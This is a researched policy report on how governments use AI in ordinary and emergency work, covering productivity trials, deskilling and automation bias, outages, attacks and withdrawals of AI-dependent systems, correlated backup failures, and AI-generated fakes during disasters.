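In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds a language model into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year, though 17% noticed no clear saving.

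*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues without it. After adjusting for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, about 4% of working time. But many users had volunteered, and the estimate relies on staff's own reports. The trial also excluded front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres, whose workload surges in an emergency.

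A third evaluation was less favourable. Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked staff to keep a diary for a week. It counted time as lost if they discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours on average, but the saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The department also watched six users and five non-users do set tasks, and scored their accuracy out of 5:

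| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to prove anything, but *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a randomised trial with 143 staff at Ireland's central bank, found a similar pattern. Staff with AI answered questions about documents 34% faster and 17% better, but their data analysis was 12% worse and no faster. Newer models are much better at data analysis, so that weakness has probably shrunk.

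The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Its result is compatible with the other two, because staff can save time on a task without getting more done. Some used the time for strategic work, others for training or a lunchtime walk. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in ten countries. Among those who used AI, 79% said it made them more productive, but only 29% said their employer now expected more of them. The survey recruited people online, who may be keener on technology than most officials, but it suggests that few managers have yet turned the savings into extra work.

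AI saves more time in some specialist jobs. British government software engineers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI, according to Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

### Permits, licences and backlogs

Several governments now use AI on casework itself. City of Seattle (2026) tested software that checks building permit applications before staff see them. Its checks were 87% accurate on whether an application was complete and 92% accurate on whether the design met the rules. The city found that coverage, the share of errors the software can detect, matters as much as accuracy, because applicants save the most time by avoiding a whole round of review, and one missed error can trigger another round. If the software can detect 80% of the errors a reviewer would find, an applicant with five errors has only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵)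 of catching them all beforehand.

Los Angeles uses similar software for rebuilding after the wildfires of January 2025. According to Los Angeles County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026), the software cannot yet check structural plans, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical or plumbing plans. Engineers therefore still do many of the checks that matter most for safety.

Larger gains are possible when reading and writing make up most of the work. In June 2026, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said AI was cutting months off licence reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Some of that gain may come from a May 2025 presidential order that told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a government control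 office in Brazil that produced about as many documents per case as before but finished each case faster. The office used the time saved to clear its backlog and issue many more preventive notices. The study compares the office before and after it adopted AI, with no control group, and reports that review by qualified staff remained indispensable.

### Why faster drafting may barely shorten an approval

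Suppose an approval takes 100 days, of which drafting takes 20. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, it takes two days and the approval takes 82. In general, if a task makes up a share p of a process that takes T days, and AI makes the task s times faster, then

new time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

If a document takes 100 days to complete and drafting accounts for 20 of them, instant drafting would still leave 80 days. Halving the time spent on the other steps, without AI, would cut the total to 60. Faster drafting can also lengthen the queue for legal review. If lawyers can review 10 documents a week and drafters start sending them 15, the backlog grows by five a week.

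Pahlka argues that American government spends much of those other 80 days on procedure that has built up over decades. Her main example is a federal information security law that gives agencies a list of about 300 controls. Software teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project, but they often have to implement all of them, because managers at each level must approve the launch and few can judge which controls matter. This adds months or years and takes time away from testing, so the software may end up less secure. She expects rules on AI to become rigid in a similar way. For example, if agencies consult the public on an AI system through the usual federal process, which takes four years on average, the technology will be obsolete before they finish.

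Her evidence is mostly cases she knows well, so it doesn't show how much delay procedure causes overall. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) reviews the research on permitting and finds strong evidence that it slows infrastructure projects, but no reliable estimate of how much. Most of the burden seems to come from steps that agencies and developers take to avoid losing in court. AI could add to this burden, because a cautious agency may write longer reviews if drafting becomes easier. Some procedure is still worth the burden. Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, for example, needed more legal scrutiny.

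Old records and slow purchasing can hold up work too. Software could extract data from scanned federal retirement files in seconds, but staff would still have to fetch the paper originals from underground storage in Pennsylvania (Lewis, 2026, *AI in government*). The US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would take two to three years, and it moved the system to a supplier's cloud service instead (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). Daftari also cites a RAND study that counted 1,179 AI products with possible uses in emergency management and listed funding, staffing, technical capacity and procurement among the main barriers to adopting them.

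In a severe emergency, governments suspend many of their usual procedures. If ministers cut the other 80 days to five, the whole process takes 25 days, 20 of them for drafting, and making drafting ten times faster reduces the total to seven. AI could therefore save a much larger share of the time in a crisis than in an ordinary approval, provided that officials have decided in advance which steps they can safely skip.

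### Taking over when the machine cannot cope

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines factories and aircraft in which designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely do the work by hand lose their skill at it, but the cases in which they must take over are often the hardest. The first supervisors of an automated plant cope fairly well because they once ran it manually, which their successors have never done. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

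A flood forecaster who receives a good AI forecast every day would have little recent practice at judging even an ordinary flood, yet would have to take over when gauges fail or a river rises beyond anything in the training data.

Automation bias adds to the problem. People may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. A reviewer who finds only one error in 200 cases feels little need to check the next one closely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Expertise gave partial protection, so an agency whose staff lose expertise will also become worse at catching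 its software's mistakes.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

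The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 in the later period, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found less. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials generally show that such software raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study did not test whether the doctors recovered their skill after a few weeks without AI.

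The result applies best to officials who do similar work, such as looking for damage in satellite images or for forged documents among thousands of claims. It applies less well to planning an evacuation or advising on school closures, which are rare tasks that officials have had little chance to practise. In such jobs AI may do more harm to junior staff, who learn to judge a situation partly by writing the routine briefings that AI now drafts. Participants in an Australian government trial of Copilot worried that it could leave them without deep knowledge of their subjects, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. The fear is plausible, but the trial did not test whether it came true.

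*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then immediately answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, but they did substantially better only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exercise took about 20 minutes, so it cannot show what years of reliance would do. The paper also cites other experiments in which people did worse after AI was taken away.

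### Expertise lost through contracts and staff cuts

Governments can lose expertise without any AI. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency during its 2020 crisis and found that none of its 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems fitted together. Many did understand the tender for a replacement, which had been under way for 11 years. An agency in this position has to ask suppliers what it needs, and Lewis warns that suppliers will define the problem to suit themselves. The NHS's dependence on Palantir raises a similar concern.

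England's test-and-trace programme for COVID-19 shows how outsourcing can erode officials' expertise in an emergency. In March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the programme was still employing about 2,500 consultants at an average of around £1,100 a day, or £2.75 million a day in total. Hiring them was defensible in spring 2020, when officials had to build a national service within weeks. Relying on them a year later was harder to justify, because consultants take much of what they learn with them when they leave. The committee concluded in October 2021 that the programme had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission. Slow test results and people's reluctance to isolate also contributed to that failure, so it doesn't show how much difference outsourcing made.

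The US National Weather Service lost roughly 600 staff in the first half of 2025, more than a tenth of its workforce, through dismissals and early retirement. It reduced or stopped weather balloon launches at about ten sites, and some local offices could no longer cover every night shift. The government later allowed the agency to hire about 450 people, but new staff take years to gain the experience of those who left.

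The floods in central Texas in July 2025, which killed more than 130 people, show how hard it is to measure the effect of losing experienced staff. The local forecast office had extra staff on duty that night and issued warnings hours before the worst flooding. But the meteorologist who coordinated with local emergency managers had taken early retirement in April, and nobody had replaced him. No one has shown that his absence led to more deaths. Still, his work depended largely on knowing which people to call and having their trust, and a better forecasting model would not have replaced that.

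The CDC announced about 2,400 job cuts in April 2025 and later reinstated several hundred people. In October it sent layoff notices to about 1,300 more, then withdrew roughly 700 within days as mistakes. The cuts' effects on health will be hard to isolate because outbreaks vary so much from year to year. The immediate harm is to surveillance and investigation, and weaker surveillance would also leave AI forecasting models with worse data.

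### Does AI hide a government's mistakes?

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that ministers could lose control to AI while still signing every decision. Niu compares them to emperors in imperial China, who lost power to the officials who chose which documents reached them and drafted their replies. Ministers could similarly lose power to software that ranks, summarises and drafts documents if approving a polished draft is much easier than checking the records behind it. Niu predicts that the more digital a government is, the more of its failures it will deal with internally, so fewer will become public.

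The paper tests this on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a public database of AI incidents and a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. A country whose index rose by 0.1 was about ten percentage points less likely to have any recorded incident the following year. With only 80 observations, this result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second model's result is significant, but that model covers only six countries. In years when a country had at least one recorded incident, the index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person.

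These results provide little support for the theory. The index measures websites and online services rather than officials' use of AI, and the database covers companies' AI as well as governments'. The data don't measure officials' expertise or control. Niu also acknowledges that a country may record fewer incidents because it is safer or only because fewer are reported. Robodebt, one of the paper's main examples, fits the theory poorly because the problem was how ministers responded to criticism rather than a lack of public attention. Newspapers and the national ombudsman had criticised the scheme by April 2017, and ministers kept it going for more than two years after that.

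One of Niu's proposals is useful even if the theory is wrong. When AI prepares a briefing, it could attach a list of the documents it found but left out, with the reasons. An official could then check whether, say, the AI had left out every report from one region.

### Agencies that never had the expertise

An agency with few specialists may have no expertise at all without AI, as with flood forecasting in countries that have few hydrologists. Cruces and colleagues found that AI helped less educated people most, narrowing the gap between their scores and those of more educated people from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. The less educated group remained behind once the AI was gone. AI might similarly help a county's only emergency planner draft an evacuation plan or work through federal aid rules, but the planner would still need to recognise a bad plan.

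Large agencies have so far gained more from AI than small ones. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that AI use in the US federal government is accelerating but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Those agencies can more easily afford people who know how to buy, test and correct the software.

In-house teams can build that knowledge. Pahlka contrasts the Education Department, whose contractors delivered a badly flawed student aid form, with the US tax authority, whose own team built a free online filing service. In a survey, 90% of users rated the service excellent or above average. Neither project used AI, as far as she knows, but agencies need the same skills to use it well. But such teams are easy to lose. The tax authority withdrew the service before the 2026 filing season. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build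 a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that permitting reform will work only if Congress also pays to rebuild the agencies' capacity.

### The cost of adopting AI slowly

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments also take a risk by being cautious about adopting AI. If companies and private citizens adopt it much faster than the government does, officials will fall behind those they regulate and may be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates. A government that waits may also have to adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with untrained staff and untested systems. The COVID-19 pandemic lends some support to this last point, since governments that had not prepared fraud checks or data systems had to improvise them at great expense.

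The argument in *The AI Adoption Gap* is mostly a forecast, and how fast governments adopt AI is a poor measure of their capacity. An agency could give every official an AI assistant and still be unable to judge the assistants' output. One reader objected that the essay says too little about the danger of governments becoming dependent on AI. Both concerns are reasons to adopt AI early for work that staff can easily check or redo, and more slowly where a mistake could kill people and nobody could take over from the AI.

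### What people should keep practising

Tasks that AI does for officials are worth practising regularly if they can't wait for failed software to be restored and the skill takes a long time to rebuild. Officials don't need to practise writing minutes, for example, because someone can take notes if the software stops working.

By that test, forecasters should sometimes predict a flood from gauge readings before seeing the AI's forecast. Epidemiologists should investigate outbreaks in person and estimate growth from raw case counts. Benefits staff should be able to pay people from a stored list and decide disputed claims from the evidence. Emergency managers should be able to ration supplies and order an evacuation using only phone and radio reports, and should know their local counterparts before an emergency. Each agency also needs some people who know the subject as well as the software,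 so that they can tell when a model is wrong.

Agencies can keep staff's skills in use during normal work by giving them a small share of cases without the AI's answer, then comparing their answers with the AI's. The comparison also measures how often the software is wrong. Managers must first know which tasks depend on AI, and many don't. In the European Union countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% of public workers used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

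AI could free up enough time for officials to practise their skills. An official who saves 19 minutes a day gains between six and seven hours a month, and a monthly half-day exercise would use a little more than half of that. There is little evidence on how often officials need to practise a skill to keep it, so agencies would have to find out by testing their staff without AI.

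## What happens when AI-dependent emergency systems fail or are attacked?

Officials need their own skills most when software stops working or gives wrong answers. Emergency systems can crash, come under attack, make errors that nobody notices, or become unavailable because a supplier withdraws them. Most well-documented failures involved ordinary software, but AI systems depend on the same networks, cloud services and security tools. Emergency call centres coped fairly well with an outage of a few hours. Silent errors are harder to guard against because nobody knows to switch to the fallback.

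| Failure | Case | Cause | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | Google's earthquake alerts, Türkiye, 2023 | Algorithm underestimated the earthquake | Seconds, but Google took over two years to disclose it | Automated software misjudged the event |
| Outage | CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About three hours for New Hampshire's 911 service | None known |
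| Attack | CodeRED alert service, 2025 | Ransomware | At least 12 days around St. Louis | None known |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government order | 19 days | The AI worked, but customers could not use it |

### An earthquake the software underestimated

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in people's phones to detect an earthquake's first waves, which travel faster than the ones that do most of the damage. TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake* explains that phones that detect these waves send a signal and a rough location to Google's servers, which combine many signals to estimate the earthquake's position and magnitude. People further away can then get a warning before the worst shaking arrives. A "Take Action" alert sounds a loud alarm, while a "Be Aware" alert is for light shaking and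 is easy to miss.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye, but Google's alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. Because of this error, Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts, the stronger of its two warnings, and about 500,000 Be Aware alerts, according to Android Central's *Google admits its alert system failed to accurately warn people*. Arab News' *Google admits failures over Turkiye earthquake phone warnings* (2025) reports that at least 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds' warning. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day and sent Take Action alerts to just 8,158 phones.

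Nobody can say how many lives better alerts would have saved. The first earthquake struck before dawn, and 35 seconds of warning is enough time to take cover but not to leave a tall building.

Google at first said the system had worked well. BBC reporters spoke to people across the earthquake zone for months and found nobody who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake (*Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*). In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), Google's researchers eventually attributed the failure to limitations in the detection algorithms. By then the system had sent alerts in 98 countries. Many earthquake-prone countries have no seismic network of their own to check the system against, so their governments needed to know about the failure much sooner.

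Google's engineers changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, and the system generated alerts for 10 million people, according to Geographical. That is weak evidence about the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew which earthquake they would test the system on. A better test came in 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Marmara Ereğlisi in north-western Türkiye. The system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with a median of 56 seconds' warning before weak shaking, as Google's researchers report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026). But the 2023 earthquake released about 250 times as much energy, so the system still hasn't been tested on a comparable one in Türkiye.

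The case is relevant even if the detection algorithms did not use machine learning, because AI flood models have a similar weakness. They perform worst on the rare, very large floods that matter most.

### An outage at emergency call centres

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a flawed update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. The update caused a memory error that crashed Windows computers around the world, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. Emergency call centres in roughly half of American states reported problems with their dispatch software to authorities (Communications Daily, 2024).

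In most of these places people could still call 911. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* reports that staff in Phoenix, Arizona, answered calls as usual but recorded the details by hand. The City of Portland briefly switched to manual call-taking and had its dispatch system running again by 6 a.m. The disruption was worse in New Hampshire, where the fault hit the whole state's 911 service at around 1 a.m. Staff could see calls coming in but could not process them normally. They switched to backup systems, and the main system was fully restored by about 4 a.m., according to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024).

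During the CrowdStrike outage, some hospitals delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* notes that hospitals were also affected when local call centres went down.

The outage is encouraging evidence that manual fallback can work, but it began in the middle of an ordinary night. Suppose ten call-takers can handle 120 calls an hour with dispatch software and 80 by hand. At 50 calls an hour, losing the software makes little difference. If a storm raises the rate to 110, they can still keep up using the software, but without it the queue grows by 30 calls an hour.

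### An attack on a warning service

American cities and counties use CodeRED to send evacuation notices, severe weather warnings and other alerts to residents' phones. The criminal group INC Ransom says it broke into the service on 1 November 2025 and encrypted its files on 10 November. CPO Magazine reports that the group asked for $950,000, then $450,000, and rejected an offer of $150,000 from Crisis24, which runs CodeRED.

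Crisis24 permanently replaced the old platform with a new one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the company used a backup from 31 March to move customers over, so some user accounts were missing. A resident who had signed up over the summer might therefore have expected warnings but not received them. *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St. Louis region* (Dissent, 2025) reports that on 22 November cities and counties around St. Louis, Missouri, still could not use the service to send tornado warnings. The National Weather Service could still send its own tornado warnings to phones, but it does not normally tell people which streets to evacuate or which shelters are open.

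The attack did not affect every customer equally. In their *CodeRED / Crisis24 System Update* (2025), Montana's Wheatland and Golden Valley Counties told residents that neither county had experienced any disruption.

The attack also cut some local authorities off from one obvious alternative, the federal government's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). IPAWS lets local officials send alerts to every phone in an area, but they need software to write and submit those alerts, and some used CodeRED. City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) explains that IPAWS disconnected these authorities as a precaution. They could then use IPAWS only if they had another way to access it.

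### When a government withdraws the model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That day Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It later allowed release to certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

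This is the only one of the four cases that certainly involved modern AI, and the models themselves had not failed. No emergency service is known to have stopped working as a result. The order named only the two newest model families, so an agency could have switched to an older model, but it would have had to check that its instructions and procedures still worked with it.

The speed of the decision is worrying for governments outside the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign disaster agency could therefore lose access to a model without notice, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. A contract with the supplier would offer little protection, because the supplier has to obey the order.

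### Why backups fail together

A backup system protects an agency only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose an agency has two alert systems, each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

Now suppose that both systems run on the same cloud provider, and that the provider causes half of each system's failures. The provider is then down 0.5% of the time, so both systems are down together for about 44 hours a year, roughly fifty times as long as if their failures were independent.

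In general, if each system fails a share p of the time, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Failures with a common cause | Time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

Even if only a tenth of failures have a common cause, the two systems fail together about eleven times as often as independent ones would. In the cloud example, better software for the second system would hardly help, because the agency would still lose both systems for 44 hours a year even if the second never failed on its own. Moving the second system to another provider would cut that shared downtime to under an hour.

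Planners can easily overlook a cause that would make both a system and its backup unavailable. According to Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024), 41 American states used CrowdStrike, so a county that expected a neighbour to take its emergency calls might have found that the same update had crashed the neighbour's computers. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, *Managing the AI Future*, 2026). A customer with its main system in one country and its backup in the other could have lost both. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, so a foreign agency could not have counted on replacing Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's.

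The calculation also treats an hour of failure in a quiet week as equal to an hour of failure during a flood. Failures are more likely during emergencies, because disasters overload systems and attackers can choose when to strike. A global catastrophe might also cut power and networks for both systems at once.

### AI on both sides of cyber defence

AI can help governments find weaknesses in shared software before criminals do, but it also helps criminals exploit them. In October 2026, both effects appeared in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Two flaws in it let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

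A PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw during an audit in 2024, but work on it repeatedly stalled because nobody had shown that an attacker could use it and the possible fixes had drawbacks. On 30 July 2026, Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, began looking for flaws in PHP with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) states that Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, used AI to find variants of the attack and test the patches. Austin also credits his own knowledge of old PHP bugs and warns that a generic prompt would not have been enough.

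The developers had about ten weeks to prepare a fix, but website operators had hours to install it. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project brought the release forward a day to 21 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack, and another company released software containing the fix more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to work out what had changed.

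The European Union's cyber agency advised organisations that could not patch PHP security flaws in time to take their sites offline. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the shutdowns that followed. Germany's federal IT provider took down several sites, France's interior ministry took down the sites of local prefectures, and Finland closed the government's public web services. In the Netherlands, the main government portal, the Port of Rotterdam and many hospitals took their sites offline. Most of these shutdowns were precautions, and several national agencies had seen no attacks on their own country's sites.

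Attempted attacks rose sharply soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), but *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The shutdowns and quick patching may be part of the reason, so the lack of damage does not prove that the danger was small or that the shutdowns were excessive.

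Officials also had reason to worry because in July attackers had begun using a flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its patch came out (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026). If a ministry needs two days to patch 1,000 servers at a steady rate, it will have patched only about 31 after 90 minutes. Taking the rest offline for a few hours is a reasonable choice, although it would do much more harm during a flood or an epidemic, when people need those sites for instructions.

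AI seems to have helped the defenders more in this case. The first known attempt to use the flaws came on 17 October, more than two months after Calif's report. Amazon recorded the attempt on a decoy server but does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Finding flaws faster makes governments safer only if they can also patch faster. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. An up-to-date list of each agency's software would have saved them much of that time. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Moussouris, a specialist in how companies disclose security flaws, expects many more such cases as researchers use AI to examine widely shared code.

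### What the remedies cost

Manual fallback worked in Phoenix and Portland because people can write down an address as well as a computer can. But no team could grade 100,000 buildings or score thousands of phone records in an afternoon, so the realistic fallback for much of what AI does is a simpler rule. If Greece's Eva system had failed in August 2020, border staff could have tested travellers at random and found about 54% as many infections. Togo could have paid people in the poorest occupations first and reached slightly fewer of the people it meant to help. These losses are tolerable, but only if someone has already written the rule down and staff know when to use it.

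Exercises without the system show whether staff can manage. Hospitals that use the NHS data platform, for example, need to know whether they could work without it during an outage, as well as whether NHS England could restore it. Exercises also reveal unexpected faults. Police in Great Falls, Montana, discovered that CodeRED was down while preparing a scheduled test alert, according to BeyondMachines' *Nationwide CodeRED emergency alert system Compromised by ransomware gang*. Exercises mainly require staff time. If 30 people spend four hours on an exercise four times a year, that takes 480 hours a year, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Agencies seem to have published few results from such drills, so the best evidence comes from real outages, which were mostly short.

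Local copies of important records are cheap to store. A relief agency could save its list of recipients every night, and a hospital could save its bed and patient lists every hour. CodeRED's seven-month-old backup shows why the copies need to be recent. If 1% of residents changed their phone number each month, a list that old would be wrong for about 7% of them. Agencies also have to protect every copy, because each one is another set of personal data that criminals could steal.

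Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct protection against withdrawal, because neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off a copy that an agency already has. Running one can be expensive, though. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 30 billion parameters could fit on one of these chips and might be good enough to summarise reports or translate messages. The agency would also need staff to maintain and test its model, which would usually be less capable than the best commercial ones.

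A second supplier can provide cover if the first has an outage, is attacked or withdraws its service, but it may nearly double the cost, and staff have to learn both systems. In the example above, a second system on the same cloud cuts the time without any service from 88 hours a year to 44, while one on a separate cloud cuts it to less than one hour. An agency may therefore get only half the benefit of a backup if it doesn't check what the two systems share.

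These remedies do little about a silent error unless someone notices it. With a flood, officials have hours to compare predictions from different sources and can see whether the forecasts disagree. Earthquake alerts allow only seconds, so the checking has to happen beforehand. If Google had simulated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake before 2023, it might have found the flaw in its alert system.

Agencies can best secure these protections before they buy. Aqrawi-Whitcomb, who studies governments working under attack or financial strain, argues that agencies lose most of their bargaining power once a system is part of an essential service. She proposes that contracts name who can pause or reverse the system's decisions and set out how the service will run when data, connectivity or staff fall below a minimum. Her example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which runs a digital payroll for more than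 800,000 people and suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. If officials there added AI to the payroll, they would need a way to keep paying people when an attack cut the connection. Her proposal is untested, and she acknowledges that heavy requirements could exclude local firms and leave only the largest suppliers able to bid.

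## Does AI corrupt the information that crisis managers rely on?

Officials can act on false information even when all their systems are running. AI makes it easier for outsiders to fake reports of damage, introduces errors into documents that governments publish, and can change what the public believes. There is little evidence so far that any of this has seriously harmed an emergency response. In the best-documented case, a faked picture delayed 32 trains. A greater danger may be that officials sorting through many fakes will miss the true reports.

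### A faked picture of a broken bridge

On 3 December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture on social media appeared to show that part of Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge was badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

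The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025)). Because staff in such cases slow or stop trains while they inspect the site and check cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure, the fake affected a decision without anyone having to believe it.

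Stopping the trains was reasonable. Suppose a closure costs £50,000, and letting trains onto a broken bridge would do £50 million of harm on average. Closing the line is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.1% chance of being true, so Network Rail should stop trains and check even if 99 in 100 such pictures are fake. But 100 fakes a year would cost £5 million. If staff could check the bridge by camera within 15 minutes, the delay would fall by five-sixths. That would probably help more than trying to tell whether AI made the picture.

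Some fakes have effects before any emergency service responds. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recounts that in May 2023 an AI-made image of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief fall in share prices, and officials had to deny that there had been an explosion.

### Fakes during hurricanes

Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released a new version of its video generator, Sora. The news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos about the storm, most with Sora's watermark, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. One showed sharks in a flooded hotel pool, and another Kingston's airport in ruins. KSL's *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media sites* reports that these and other fakes drew millions of views.

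Fake videos of damage could send help to the wrong place. EBU's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* notes that some videos showed heavy flooding that did not match news agencies' reports from the ground. Fake videos that make a storm look harmless could be more dangerous, and some of those AFP found showed locals partying or jet skiing as Melissa approached. But nobody seems to have measured whether such videos led anyone to ignore an evacuation order or send a rescue team to the wrong place, and view counts don't measure this.

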